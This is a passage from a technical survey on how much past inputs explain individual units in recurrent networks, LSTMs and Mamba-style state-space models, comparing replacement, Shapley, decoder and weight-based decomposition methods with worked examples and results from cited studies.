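equals the total index of lag $k$. For the leaky unit at lag 0, the new input differs from the old one half of the time and then moves the activation by 2. The mean squared change is therefore 2, and dividing by twice the variance of 4/3 gives 75%, as before. One replacement provides data for many lags, because the replaced input has lag 0 when the network reads it, lag 1 a step later, and so on. It also provides data for every unit at once.

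### When inputs resemble their neighbours

Suppose instead that each input of ±1 repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, so that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.8. A unit that copies the input at lag 2 and ignores everything else still has an R² of 0.8² = 0.64 on lag 1 and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 on lag 0. An analyst who tested only lags 0 and 1 would conclude that the unit mostly depends on the previous input.

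For a window of lags 0 to 4, the scores of this unit are:

| Lag | R² alone | Loss when removed | Effect of random replacement | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 64% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 100% | 22% | 100% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 41% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Removing lag 2, the only input that the unit uses, loses just 22% of the variance, because the inputs on either side of it are equal 82% of the time, and when they are, the input between them nearly always has the same value. For a unit that copied the current input, removing that input would lose 36%, because it has a neighbour on only one side. Removal therefore makes older lags look less important than lag 0, even for units that copy them equally accurately.

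Lag 1 is a usable predictor of the unit's activation when the unit is observed on ordinary text, but replacing the input shows that lag 1 is irrelevant to what the unit computes.

Like the two-run method, random replacement produces unnatural text. If "the" becomes "tqe", a unit could respond to the misspelling rather than to the missing "h". One can instead draw the replacement from characters that are plausible given the rest of the text. But then it usually matches the original, and the score for lag 2 falls from 100% to 22%, exactly the loss from removal. Keeping the text natural therefore makes it harder to separate the effects of neighbouring inputs.

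Shapley effects divide the credit by averaging over orders. They apply a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a group among its members. One adds the lags to the set one at a time, notes how much each raises R² on entering, and averages this gain over all possible orders:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{S \not\ni k} \binom{L-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left(R^2_{S\cup\{k\}} - R^2_S\right).$$

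The sum runs over all sets $S$ of the other lags. Shapley effects are never negative, and they add up to the R² of the whole window. For independent inputs, each lag gets its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, so each of the two lags in an XOR gets 50%. For the leaky unit with repeating inputs and a window of two lags, lag 0 gets 50.4% and lag 1 gets 46.9%, which add up to the 97.3% they explain together.

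The shares add up properly, but they don't reliably show what the unit does. In the table, the four unused lags together receive 55% of the credit. The shares also change with the window. With only lags 0 to 2, lag 2 would get 61% instead of 45%. Ten lags require the R² of 1,024 sets, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of orders.

Random replacement is a good way to find the lags that affect a unit. Computing R² for sets of those lags then shows how few are enough to approximate the unit. If a lag has a high R² on its own but replacing it has no effect, it is probably correlated with another lag that does affect the unit.

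### Recency before training

Researchers have studied the influence of past inputs in many recurrent networks, though often with scores other than these, and often for whole states or outputs rather than individual units. Even before training, a network with small random weights arranges its states by recent inputs, and *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková) explains why.

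Their networks use a sigmoid function with values between 0 and 1. When two states receive the same symbol, the distance between them shrinks to at most $C < 1$ times its previous value. Two histories that end in the same $r$ symbols therefore lead to states no further apart than $C^r\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of units. For 16 units and weights drawn between −0.5 and 0.5, as in their experiments, $C$ is typically around 0.6. Ten shared symbols then bring two states within about 0.024 of each other, where the greatest possible distance is 4. So even before training, the states form clusters according to the last few symbols.

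To test how useful these clusters are, Tiňo and colleagues grouped a network's states into up to 300 clusters, counted how often each symbol followed each cluster, and predicted the next symbol from these counts. They compared the results with Markov models that predict from recent symbols and look further back only where this helps. The score is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for guessing evenly among the four symbols.

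One data set recorded changes in the activity of a chaotic laser, with 8,000 symbols for training and 2,000 for testing. The best Markov model scored 0.20, the clusters of the untrained networks 0.17, and the trained networks 0.14, so training added little. The other was a language of nested strings such as 122443, where the second half mirrors the first and a fixed window of past symbols is not enough. The best Markov model scored 0.62, the untrained networks 0.68, and the trained networks 0.52, against a calculated optimum of 0.477.

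These results concern whole states, but they suggest a control for single units. If recent lags dominate a trained unit, training may not be the cause, so the analyst should compute the same ranking with the network's initial weights. The argument depends on small weights and does not cover every way of initialising a network.

### Reading past characters back from the state

Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, kept the network's weights fixed and trained a separate decoder for each lag and each layer to recover the past character from the state. The decoders' accuracies form the network's "memory signature".

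In a one-layer GRU trained to predict Shakespeare, recall of past characters declined steadily with the lag, and the decline differed between characters. The state preserved "q" comparatively well, although the network was poor at predicting when "q" would appear. The network was better at predicting "y", but its state preserved that character less well. In networks for newspaper text, enlarging the state from 80 to 640 units made much more of the history recoverable and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 15%.

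The signature also depends on the training text. After training an LSTM on Shakespeare, Koppula and colleagues retrained it on 5% of their newspaper corpus. Its signature then looked more like that of a network trained on newspapers from the start, including a weaker memory for "k", "l" and "m". So a ranking of lags from one kind of text may not hold after even brief retraining on another.

How accurately a decoder can recover a past input from the state does not show how much of each unit's variance that lag explains, as the two-unit example in the previous section demonstrated. When inputs are correlated, a decoder can also infer inputs that the state has not retained. In the repeating sequence of ±1, a decoder could correctly identify the input at lag 2 90% of the time from a state that retained only the input at lag 1. Koppula and colleagues' decoders were generally at least as large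 as the recurrent part of the network, so they could learn similar regularities in spelling.

In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (Sennhauser and Berwick, 2018), whether a lag mattered depended on what the network had read. The LSTMs read 100-character strings of square and curly brackets and predicted the type of a closing bracket. Once a pair of brackets has closed, nothing inside it can affect later predictions. In "{[{}][", for example, only the outermost "{" and the final "[" still matter.

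A second LSTM was trained to recover earlier characters from the state of a network with 20 hidden units. For the fourth-to-last character (lag 3), it got the bracket type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if the character still mattered and 33% of the time if it didn't. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Beyond about ten characters, it could no longer recover the irrelevant brackets at all.

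This result is about the state, but it exposes a weakness in any ranking of a unit's lags. Suppose a unit copies the input at lag 1 after one marker and the input at lag 3 after another. If the markers are equally common and the inputs are independent signs, each lag alone explains 25% of the variance, and the two together explain 50%. Explaining the other half requires including the marker. A list of lags with percentages would make this unit look like a mixture of two inputs, although it copies exactly one each time.

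The network's selection of relevant characters did not follow a general rule for brackets. Sennhauser and Berwick trained networks with ten hidden units on strings in which the distance between matching brackets was 2, 6, 10 and so on, leaving out the distances in between. At the omitted distances, the error was on average 5.4 times as high. So lags that matter for strings like those used in training may matter less for slightly different ones.

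Researchers have since reconstructed whole texts from the states of newer models. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) froze a pretrained Mamba and trained a second Mamba to reconstruct the input text from the first model's final state (*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*). For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and reconstruction scored 98.6 out of 100 for texts of four tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

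The type of token mattered as well as the length of the text. In news texts of 256 tokens, the small model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers, compared with 22.7% for a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues link such losses to the tokens' rarity in the training data. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of position. According to the text, tokens at the beginning were forgotten up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the relevant plot, there were more errors at later positions. The decoder was also a language model, so it could fill in some words by guessing.

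Other measures describe how much memory a model uses without identifying the lags. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma et al., 2025) treats a layer as a matrix that turns inputs into outputs, and computes the rank of the part that links past inputs to present and future outputs. The leaky unit has a rank of 1, although all past inputs affect it. If a channel repeats the input from 50 steps ago, only one lag affects its present output, but its rank is 50 because it has to store the last 50 inputs.

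### How long single units stay affected

The most direct evidence for single units comes from *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020), which studied an existing word-level LSTM with two layers of 650 units. The test used 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* with ", and" in the middle. The network read the second part of each sentence after its real first part and after 30 first parts from elsewhere in the novel. Since the second part was identical each time, any remaining difference in a unit's activation had to come from the earlier words. A unit's timescale is the number of shared words needed for this difference to fall by half.

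Of the 635 upper-layer units with measurable timescales, about 70% had timescales of less than three words, and only about 13% had timescales of more than seven. Some units still showed a large difference after 20 words. Timescales in a character-level LSTM were also mostly short, with over 63% of units below three characters, fewer than 15% above ten, and a maximum of 50 characters.

This is a version of the two-run method for R², with the shared words as the chosen window, so one can roughly convert the timescales to R². If the difference between the two runs halves, its square falls to a quarter, and the shared words explain about 75% of the variance. This is exact for the leaky unit, with a timescale of one step. By this conversion, the last three words explain at least 75% of the variance of most upper-layer units. The estimate is loose because Chien and colleagues averaged absolute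 differences, and squaring gives more weight to a few large ones. It also doesn't establish whether a table of three words could achieve this R² with a realistic amount of text.

The timescales were fairly stable across texts, with a correlation of 0.82 between the novel and Wikipedia. Moving the split from ", and" to the 15th word of a sentence gave timescales that correlated at 0.83 with the original ones. But when the first part ended in a full stop, the earlier words had almost no effect on most units. As with the brackets, whether a word at lag 5 matters depends on what came after it.

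Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the real first part instead of replacing them. Most units' timescales hardly changed, which they take as evidence that these units mainly register which words occurred. For a subset that included almost all the long-timescale units, shuffling gave shorter timescales than replacement did. These units seem to depend on a coherent earlier phrase, so a sum of separate effects for each lag would probably describe them poorly.

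The earlier words affected the upper layer for longer than they affected the lower one. Koppula and colleagues, however, found that past characters became harder to recover in the higher layers of their language models. Both findings can hold, because an upper layer can encode, for example, that a sentence is a question long after its exact letters have become unrecoverable. When Koppula and colleagues doubled the depth of their decoders for the upper layers, recall rose by less than 5%, so weak decoders explain at most a small part of the drop in recovery.

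The network's few slow units contribute to its predictions. When Chien and colleagues switched off ten of the slowest, prediction got worse only for the last words of sentences, where the most context has accumulated. Switching off nine other units, which had medium to long timescales and strong connections to the rest of the network, made prediction worse throughout. A GRU and a smaller LSTM also had few slow units, but their timescales and connections were related differently.

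In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) isolated each LSTM cell from the others, gave it an input that jumps from 0 to 1, and timed how long its output took to settle. In a network of 64 cells that classified handwritten digits pixel by pixel, about 20 cells settled quickly and about ten settled slowly. The slow cells also responded later when the complete network read a digit. However, isolating a cell removes any influence that reaches it through other units, so the settling time can greatly understate how far back a cell's inputs matter.

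This is less of a problem in state-space models such as Mamba, because within a layer each coordinate of the state is updated only from its own previous value and the layer's input. The product of a coordinate's forget factors over a text is the fraction of the first input's contribution that remains. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) computed this fraction for Falcon Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model. They classed a channel, which has its own group of state coordinates, as long-term memory if more than 70% of those coordinates retained at least 70% of the first input's contribution. Retaining that much over 100 steps requires an average forget factor above 0.996.

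Few channels qualified as long-memory, and they were concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17. Airlangga and colleagues then took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and made those channels forget at the first item of a list. Recall of that item dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. This is good evidence that the model uses these channels to retain information from the beginning of a text. It does not show that the first token explains much of their variance, since a contribution can persist in full and still be small compared with everything that arrives later. The input to a middle layer also mixes information from several tokens already.

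### How far back the output reaches

An LSTM's predictions can depend on much older words than most of its units seem to retain. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, gave trained language models only the most recent words and measured how much worse their predictions became. Perplexity was within 1% of its unlimited-context value when the models were given about 150 words on the Penn Treebank and 250 on a Wikipedia corpus.

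Part of the gap between this and timescales of a few words comes from the criterion, because a difference that halves every seven words takes about 47 words to fall to 1%. The rest may come from the few slow units, although the two studies used different LSTMs. So a small part of the hidden state's variance can carry information that the output depends on, and a table with a high R² for most units may leave that information out.

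Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what kind of information the older words provide. Shuffling the words within a 20-word stretch hurt the model's predictions a great deal when the stretch was the most recent 20 words, and far less when it was further back. Shuffling all the words more than 50 back made no difference, but replacing them with random text still hurt predictions. The output therefore depends on which distant words occurred but hardly on their exact lags, so for these words it would make more sense to count occurrences over a long stretch than to look at each lag separately.

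How much context a model uses also depends on the word it is predicting. Predicting determiners such as "the" required only the last ten words, whereas predicting infrequent words required more than 200. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs were the most useful context. Removing all of them from the context beyond the last five words raised perplexity by about 65%, whereas removing the same number of randomly chosen words raised it by 17%. The models had never trained on text altered in this way, so part of each drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Replacing single characters has the same drawback.

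In state-space models, the preference for recent inputs is partly built in. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that when all forget factors lie between 0 and 1, an input's influence on a layer's output, measured by a derivative, shrinks at least exponentially with distance. They observed this decay in Mamba models of several sizes, both at initialisation and throughout training. So, as with the small networks of Tiňo and colleagues, a trained model's preference for recent inputs is weak evidence that it learned something.

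An image experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. The models classified small pictures from a sequence of 1,024 pixels, and the researchers added noise to either the last 32 pixels or the first 32. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Model | No noise | Noise on last 32 | Noise on first 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 12.6% | 65.8% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 15.0% | 46.6% |
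| H3 (an earlier state-space model) | 65.4% | 56.9% | 65.4% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The edges of an image rarely contain its subject, so the near-collapse of Mamba and RWKV must come from the noise's position in the sequence. H3 was far less sensitive, so a recurrent state alone does not produce such an extreme bias toward recent inputs.

Exponential decay can also be slow. With a largest forget factor of 0.9999, the bound halves about every 6,900 steps. It is therefore compatible with Airlangga and colleagues' finding that Falcon Mamba recalled the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle. Each list had 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and was followed by a question about one of them. Inserting random tokens before the question reduced recall, especially of the latest items. Starting one layer from random values instead of zeros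 improved recall of the middle items, so some of the early items' advantage may come from entering an empty state.

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a Mamba model with seven billion parameters was worse at finding a false statement hidden in a long document when the statement was near the beginning. These documents were much longer than the lists and contained much more to remember. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives that the state memory needed for recall grows in proportion to the number of facts. When there is little else to store, a recurrent model can retrieve information from very far back. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters perfectly retrieved a key phrase hidden among many repetitions of a single sentence, in texts of up to 19,600 tokens.

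## Can the dependence be read from the weights?

The methods above all need recorded activations or extra runs of the network. But the trained parameters determine every unit's value for any input, so one can also try to calculate each past input's contribution from the parameters alone. In a linear network this takes a few lines of algebra. Unit values in several nonlinear networks can also be written as exact sums over past inputs, but the terms of these sums are easy to misread.

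### Linear recurrences

In a linear recurrence $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, the input at lag $k$ contributes exactly $A^k B\,x_{t-k}$ to the state, as in the calculation of memory capacity. This holds whatever the other inputs are, and row $i$ of $A^kB$ gives the contribution to unit $i$. If the inputs are independent numbers of equal variance, lag $k$ explains the share

$$\frac{(A^kB)_i^2}{\sum_j (A^jB)_i^2}$$

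of the unit's variance. For the leaky unit, $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$, which gives the familiar 75% and 18.75% without any data. Correlated inputs leave the contributions unchanged, but the shares then overlap, as before.

Some linear networks have an exact window. In the earlier two-unit example, one unit copied the current input and the other added a tenth of the copy's previous value. Its matrices are

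$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $A^2 = 0$, no input older than lag 1 affects either unit. In general, if $A^n = 0$, the state depends only on the last $n$ inputs.

*State space models can express n-gram languages* uses such matrices in a proof. In an n-gram language, the last $n-1$ words determine the probabilities of the next word. For any such language, the paper constructs a network that matches these probabilities arbitrarily closely, with one hidden unit for each valid combination of $n-1$ words. Each hidden unit is a sum of single-lag effects. Words interact only in the output layer, which applies a ReLU to the units and recombines them.

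Training does not produce exact zeros, so the paper instead checks whether the eigenvalues of $A$ are below 1 in absolute value, in which case $A^k$ tends to zero. In a network trained on a toy language with $n = 4$, all but one were, and the exception means that $A^k$ eventually grows. The test is weak because an eigenvalue of 0.99 passes, although it allows very slow forgetting. Eigenvalues are also a poor guide to the first few lags. Replacing 0.1 with 100 in the two-unit network leaves both eigenvalues at zero but raises the share of the first unit's variance explained by lag 1 from 1% to 99.99%.

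The trained network's states cluster by the last three words, and we can work out from the weights when this should happen. If two texts end in the same three words, their states differ by $A^3$ times the difference between their states three steps earlier. The clusters are tight if $A^3$ shrinks those differences. However, the evidence for the clusters is a plot of two principal components, which can hide differences in other directions. The sentences are also very similar. The two examples in the paper differ only in a name, an hour, an adjective and the last word, so most of the older words would match anyway.

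### Small changes in a nonlinear network

In the tanh network $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t + b)$, an input's contribution has no fixed size, but one can calculate the effect of a small change in it. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_{t-k}} = D_t W\, D_{t-1} W \cdots D_{t-k+1} W\, D_{t-k} U,$$

where $D_s$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $1 - h_{s,i}^2$, the slopes of tanh at step $s$. Without the squashing function every $D_s$ would be the identity, and the product would be $W^kU$, the linear result.

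The product usually shrinks with lag because no slope exceeds 1. If $W$ multiplies the length of every vector by at most $s < 1$, which is one of Jaeger's tests, the product shrinks at least as fast as $s^k$. The product can also shrink when $W$ lengthens some vectors. A unit with a value of 0.9 has a slope of 0.19, so even with a recurrent weight of 2 it passes on only 38% of a small change. Training uses the same products to adjust the weights, so these networks have trouble learning from old inputs (the "vanishing gradient" problem).

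The slopes depend on the activations, so the product differs from text to text, and even for one text it applies only to small changes. For example, a single input of −3 switches the earlier unit $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ from +0.96 to −0.96, and it stays there as long as the following inputs are zero. But at +0.96 the unit passes on only 17% of a small change at each step, so the derivative at lag 10 is about a billionth. Someone looking only at the derivatives would wrongly conclude that the unit has almost no memory.

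Looking at $W$ alone can lead to the opposite mistake. *State space models can express n-gram languages* also trains an RNN that applies a ReLU at every update. Several eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix exceed 1, yet word vectors shrink towards zero when the matrix and the ReLU are applied to them repeatedly. This can happen because the ReLU removes negative values. For example, with zero input, the unit $h_t = \max(0, -2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ sends any positive activation to 0 in one step, despite its eigenvalue of −2. With a constant input of 3, however, activations of 1 and 1.01 become 1 and 0.98, then 1 and 1.04, so the gap doubles each time. A test without further input therefore doesn't establish how quickly the effect of earlier inputs fades as new ones arrive.

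### One update per symbol

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a recurrent network to make this kind of analysis exact. It has no squashing function, but each symbol selects its own matrix and offset:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

Unrolling the rule gives

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t} \left( W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}} \right) b_{x_s},$$

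where $b_{x_0}$ stands for the starting state. The state is an exact sum with one term for each past symbol. Each term depends on its own symbol and on all later ones, but not on earlier ones.

A network with one unit and two symbols shows what this means. Let the symbol "a" change $h$ to $0.9h + 1$ and let "r" (for reset) change it to 0. Starting from zero, three symbols give these contributions:

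| Symbols, oldest first | From lag 2 | From lag 1 | From lag 0 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a a | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.71 |
| r a a | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| a r a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a a r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "a" at lag 2 contributes 0.81 when the next two symbols are also "a" and nothing when either is an "r". The term listed under lag 2 is therefore an interaction of three lags, and the sum over past inputs, though exact, is not a sum of single-lag effects. If the symbols are independent and equally likely, the main effects of all lags together explain 74.6% of the unit's variance, and interactions explain the rest.

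The last few symbols still approximate the unit well. The current symbol alone explains 59.5% of its variance, the last two explain 83.6% and the last three explain 93.4%. The weights determine how much each symbol contributes, but these shares also depend on how often "r" occurs, which can't be read from the weights. If only one symbol in ten is an "r", the last two symbols explain 47%, and it takes the last 15 to explain 99%.

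Given the symbol frequencies, it is easy to calculate conditional means for rare combinations from the weights. The last $m$ symbols turn the older state $h_{t-m}$ into $P h_{t-m} + q$, where $P$ and $q$ depend only on those symbols. The conditional mean is therefore $q$ plus $P$ times the average older state. For independent inputs, that average is the same for every combination. In the example it is 0.91, so the mean after two "a"s is $1.9 + 0.81 \times 0.91 = 2.64$, however rare the pair is. In real text, the average older state varies with the symbols that follow it, so one would have to estimate it separately for each combination.

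Foerster and colleagues trained a network with 216 units and 27 matrices to predict the next character of Wikipedia text containing only letters and spaces. Its error was 1.58 bits per character, against 1.59 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. When both networks had a sixteenth as many parameters, its error was somewhat higher than the LSTM's (1.92 against 1.85). On a larger corpus with more varied characters, its error was 1.36 bits per character, against 1.1 for the LSTM.

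They also trained linear networks with one matrix for all symbols, whose units are sums of single-lag effects. The error was 3.1 bits per character with a linear output layer and 2.15 with a nonlinear one, regardless of network size. The n-gram proof shows that sums of single-lag effects are enough if there is a unit for every combination of words, but training on real text did not find such a solution.

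The contributions of past characters to the network's predictions fell off exponentially with distance into the past, quickly over the first ten or so characters and more slowly after that. When only the most recent terms were used, predictions improved rapidly as the number of characters included rose to ten, then levelled off. Older characters could still change the prediction when the leading candidates were close. After "annual reve", the network predicted "n", as in "revenue", but without the terms from "annual" it predicted "r", as in "reverse".

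One of their experiments shows how misleading the labels on the terms can be. They kept only the contributions of the spaces, and the error was still below 1 bit per character from the fourth letter of a word on. A space does not reveal which word follows it, but the matrices of all the letters since the space have multiplied its term. The term therefore also carries information about those letters, although it is labelled as the contribution of the space alone.

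### Implicit n-grams

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, bring ordinary RNNs into nearly the same form by approximation. They expand the update rule $f$ around a previous state of zero:

$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}.$$

Here $g(x) = f(x, 0)$ is the state after reading $x$ from a zero start, and $A(x)$ contains the derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one, taken at zero. For a tanh network without offsets, $g(x) = \tanh(Ux)$, and $A(x)$ is $W$ with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at that unit. Every word thus has its own vector and matrix, as in an input-switched network. Unrolling the rule gives the terms

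$$v_{i:t} = A(x_t) \cdots A(x_{i+1})\, g(x_i),$$

one for each phrase that ends at the present word. After "not very good", the state contains a term for "good", one for "very good" and one for "not very good".

Unlike the Jacobian product, these terms do not depend on the activations during a particular run, so one can calculate them for any phrase. In principle, one could use them to fill in a table for a single unit $i$ without any text. The entry for the current word $x$ after the word $y$ would be coordinate $i$ of $g(x) + A(x)g(y)$. Running the network on the two words from a zero state gives a similar table without the expansion's error, but does not separate the part due to $x$ from the part due to the pair.

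The expansion is accurate only if the hidden state is small. For the unit $\tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with zero input, the expansion doubles the activation at every step. Starting from 0.01, it gives 10.24 after ten steps, while the true activation has levelled off near 0.96.

Sun and Lu measured the approximation's error on sentences from film reviews, predicting each state from the true state one step earlier. The average error, relative to the length of the state vector, was 26.2% for a simple RNN, 21.7% for a GRU and 46.6% for an LSTM. A stronger penalty on large weights during training reduced these figures to 17.1%, 15.1% and 33.3%. Errors can build up over many steps, and Sun and Lu accept that the approximation cannot fully replace the network. They report errors only for the whole state, which could hide large differences between units.

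The terms do capture some combinations of words. Sun and Lu scored 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives by multiplying each adjective's term by the output weights of a trained sentiment classifier. For GRUs and LSTMs, the term for "not" followed by the adjective generally gave a score of the opposite sign. A sum of single-lag effects could not reverse both positive and negative scores, because "not" would shift every adjective's score in the same direction.

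They also trained new networks that compute only these terms, with $g$ and $A$ in the form they take for a GRU or an LSTM:

| Task | GRU | GRU terms only | LSTM | LSTM terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, single sentences (accuracy) | 84.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Sentiment, long reviews (accuracy) | 87.2% | 89.6% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Relations between words (F1 score) | 62.2 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
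| Names of people, places etc. (F1 score) | 67.9 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| Next word, Penn Treebank (perplexity, lower is better) | 110.1 | 111.1 | 109.8 | 113.2 |

The terms alone do as well as the full network on sentiment and almost as well on names, but they do worse on relations and slightly worse on next-word prediction. Removing the terms for short phrases and keeping only the term for the whole text so far reduced accuracy on long reviews to 50.2%, no better than guessing.

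The networks in the table learned their weights from scratch under the simplified rule, so their results show that sums of n-gram terms are sufficient for several tasks. This doesn't establish that a normally trained GRU solves the tasks the same way, and the single-step errors suggest that these terms miss a good part of its state. The sum also has as many terms as the text has words, so it can be approximated with a few lags only if the terms for longer phrases are small enough to drop.

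### Splitting an LSTM cell

LSTM cells allow an exact sum without any expansion, because the cell update only multiplies and adds. If $g_k$ again stands for the forget gate at step $k$, then

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \left( g_T \circ \cdots \circ g_{j+1} \right) \circ i_j \circ z_j.$$

Each term is the value added to the cell at step $j$, multiplied by all later forget gates. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, 2017) uses this sum to explain the network's classifications, but the sum holds for each cell separately.

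This sum is also exact, but its terms do not necessarily separate the effects of individual words. The network computes the gates and the candidate $z_j$ from the previous hidden state as well as the current word, so each term can depend on earlier words too. Suppose a cell always forgets its old value and copies the previous value of another unit. The sum then has one nonzero term, at the current step, so the cell's whole value is assigned to lag 0, even though replacing the current input would have no effect on the cell.

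Murdoch and Szlam also split the output itself. If $w$ holds the output weights of a class and $o_T$ is the final output gate, the unnormalised probability of the class is

$$\exp(w \cdot h_T) = \prod_{j=1}^{T} \exp\!\big(w \cdot (o_T \circ (\tanh c_j - \tanh c_{j-1}))\big).$$

In the exponent, each $\tanh c_j$ except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last remains (a telescoping sum). Factor $j$ counts as the contribution of word $j$, much as the changes in the hidden state do in RNNVis.

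They found that this gave too many false positives because it ignores what the cell later forgets. Their second version replaces each $c_j$ with the part of it that remains at the end. Suppose one word raises a cell from 0 to 1 and the next resets it to 0. The two words contribute +0.76 and −0.76 in the first version, and nothing in the second. Both versions sum exactly to the same output, so the sum can't be used to choose between them. Foerster and colleagues object that the decomposition is therefore exact but not unique.

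Murdoch and Szlam therefore compared how useful the versions were. They collected phrases with consistently high scores and used them as simple string-matching rules to answer questions about films using Wikipedia articles. The LSTM answered 80.1% of the questions correctly. The rules from the version that accounts for forgetting got 74.3%, those from the plain telescoping version 69.4%, and those from gradients 57.4%. So short phrases account for most of this network's answers, and accounting for forgetting helps in choosing them. These results only cover outputs on one task, and the cells may well retain much information that isn't used in the answers.

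### Mamba and other state-space models

Mamba and its relatives combine a linear update with weights that depend on the input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the update for each coordinate $m$ of a channel's state:

$$h_{t,m} = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \big( a_{t,m}\, a_{t-1,m} \cdots a_{t-k+1,m} \big)\, b_{t-k,m}\, x_{t-k},$$

where $a_{s,m}$ is the coordinate's forget factor at step $s$ and $b_{s,m}$ sets how strongly the input $x_s$ enters. The layer computes both from its inputs rather than from its state. A term therefore cannot depend on the earlier state, unlike in an LSTM, but it still depends on all later inputs.

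The step size $\Delta_s$ controls both writing and forgetting. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026), which uses the unrolled sum to select tokens in long videos, gives the forget factor as $\exp(-\Delta_s A)$ and multiplies the new input by $\Delta_s$. With $A = 1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and a step size of 3 keeps 5%. An input with a large step size acts like the "r" in the one-unit example, except that it also writes something new.

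However, even in the first layer, the input $x_s$ in this sum depends on several tokens. The layer first mixes the last few tokens with a short convolution, then applies a nonlinear activation function called SiLU. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, try to trace the layer's output back to separate positions and find that SiLU prevents an exact split. For example, if two positions contribute 1 and −1 to SiLU's argument, the sum is 0 and SiLU outputs 0. Applying SiLU to each part separately gives 0.73 and −0.27, which add up to 0.46.

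They use this separate application anyway, because it had the smallest error of the approximations they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error was 0.21 in the first 16 layers, 0.45 in the middle 16 and 0.57 in the last 16. They then removed the activation function after the convolution and trained the model further, which reduced the error to zero. On this task, at least, making the model easier to decompose barely reduced its performance: its translations from German scored 83.3 instead of 83.4.

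The approximate split also worked well on a task where the correct sources are known. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat strings of 50 tokens, so each output token has one correct source. For Mamba-2, the split identified these sources with an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the matrices of Ali and colleagues.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) treats the activation function as multiplication by a factor that depends on the data, and applies the same approach to RWKV and the related model Griffin. With SiLU, if two positions contribute 1 and −1, the factor is 0.5, so the parts are 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to the exact output of 0. But the factor depends on both positions, so neither part can be attributed to one position alone. As with the LSTM, there is more than one way to split the total.

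*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) calculates an "influence score" for each token from the layer's matrices, and stresses that the score is not an approximation. These matrices depend on the text, so one still has to run the model to obtain them, and the scores apply only to that text. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) finds only a limited number of thorough studies on explaining Mamba models, and these mostly attribute outputs. One obstacle to reading state coordinates individually is their number. Ali and colleagues count 384 channels in a layer of a very small image model, each with several coordinates, where a comparable transformer has three attention heads.

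### The choice of coordinates

Even with exact contributions, individual units may not show what the model has stored. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* examines models that store pairs of symbols and later recall one symbol from the other. The state itself shows no clear pattern, but projecting it onto the vocabulary approximately reproduces the list of stored pairs, so the information is spread over many coordinates.

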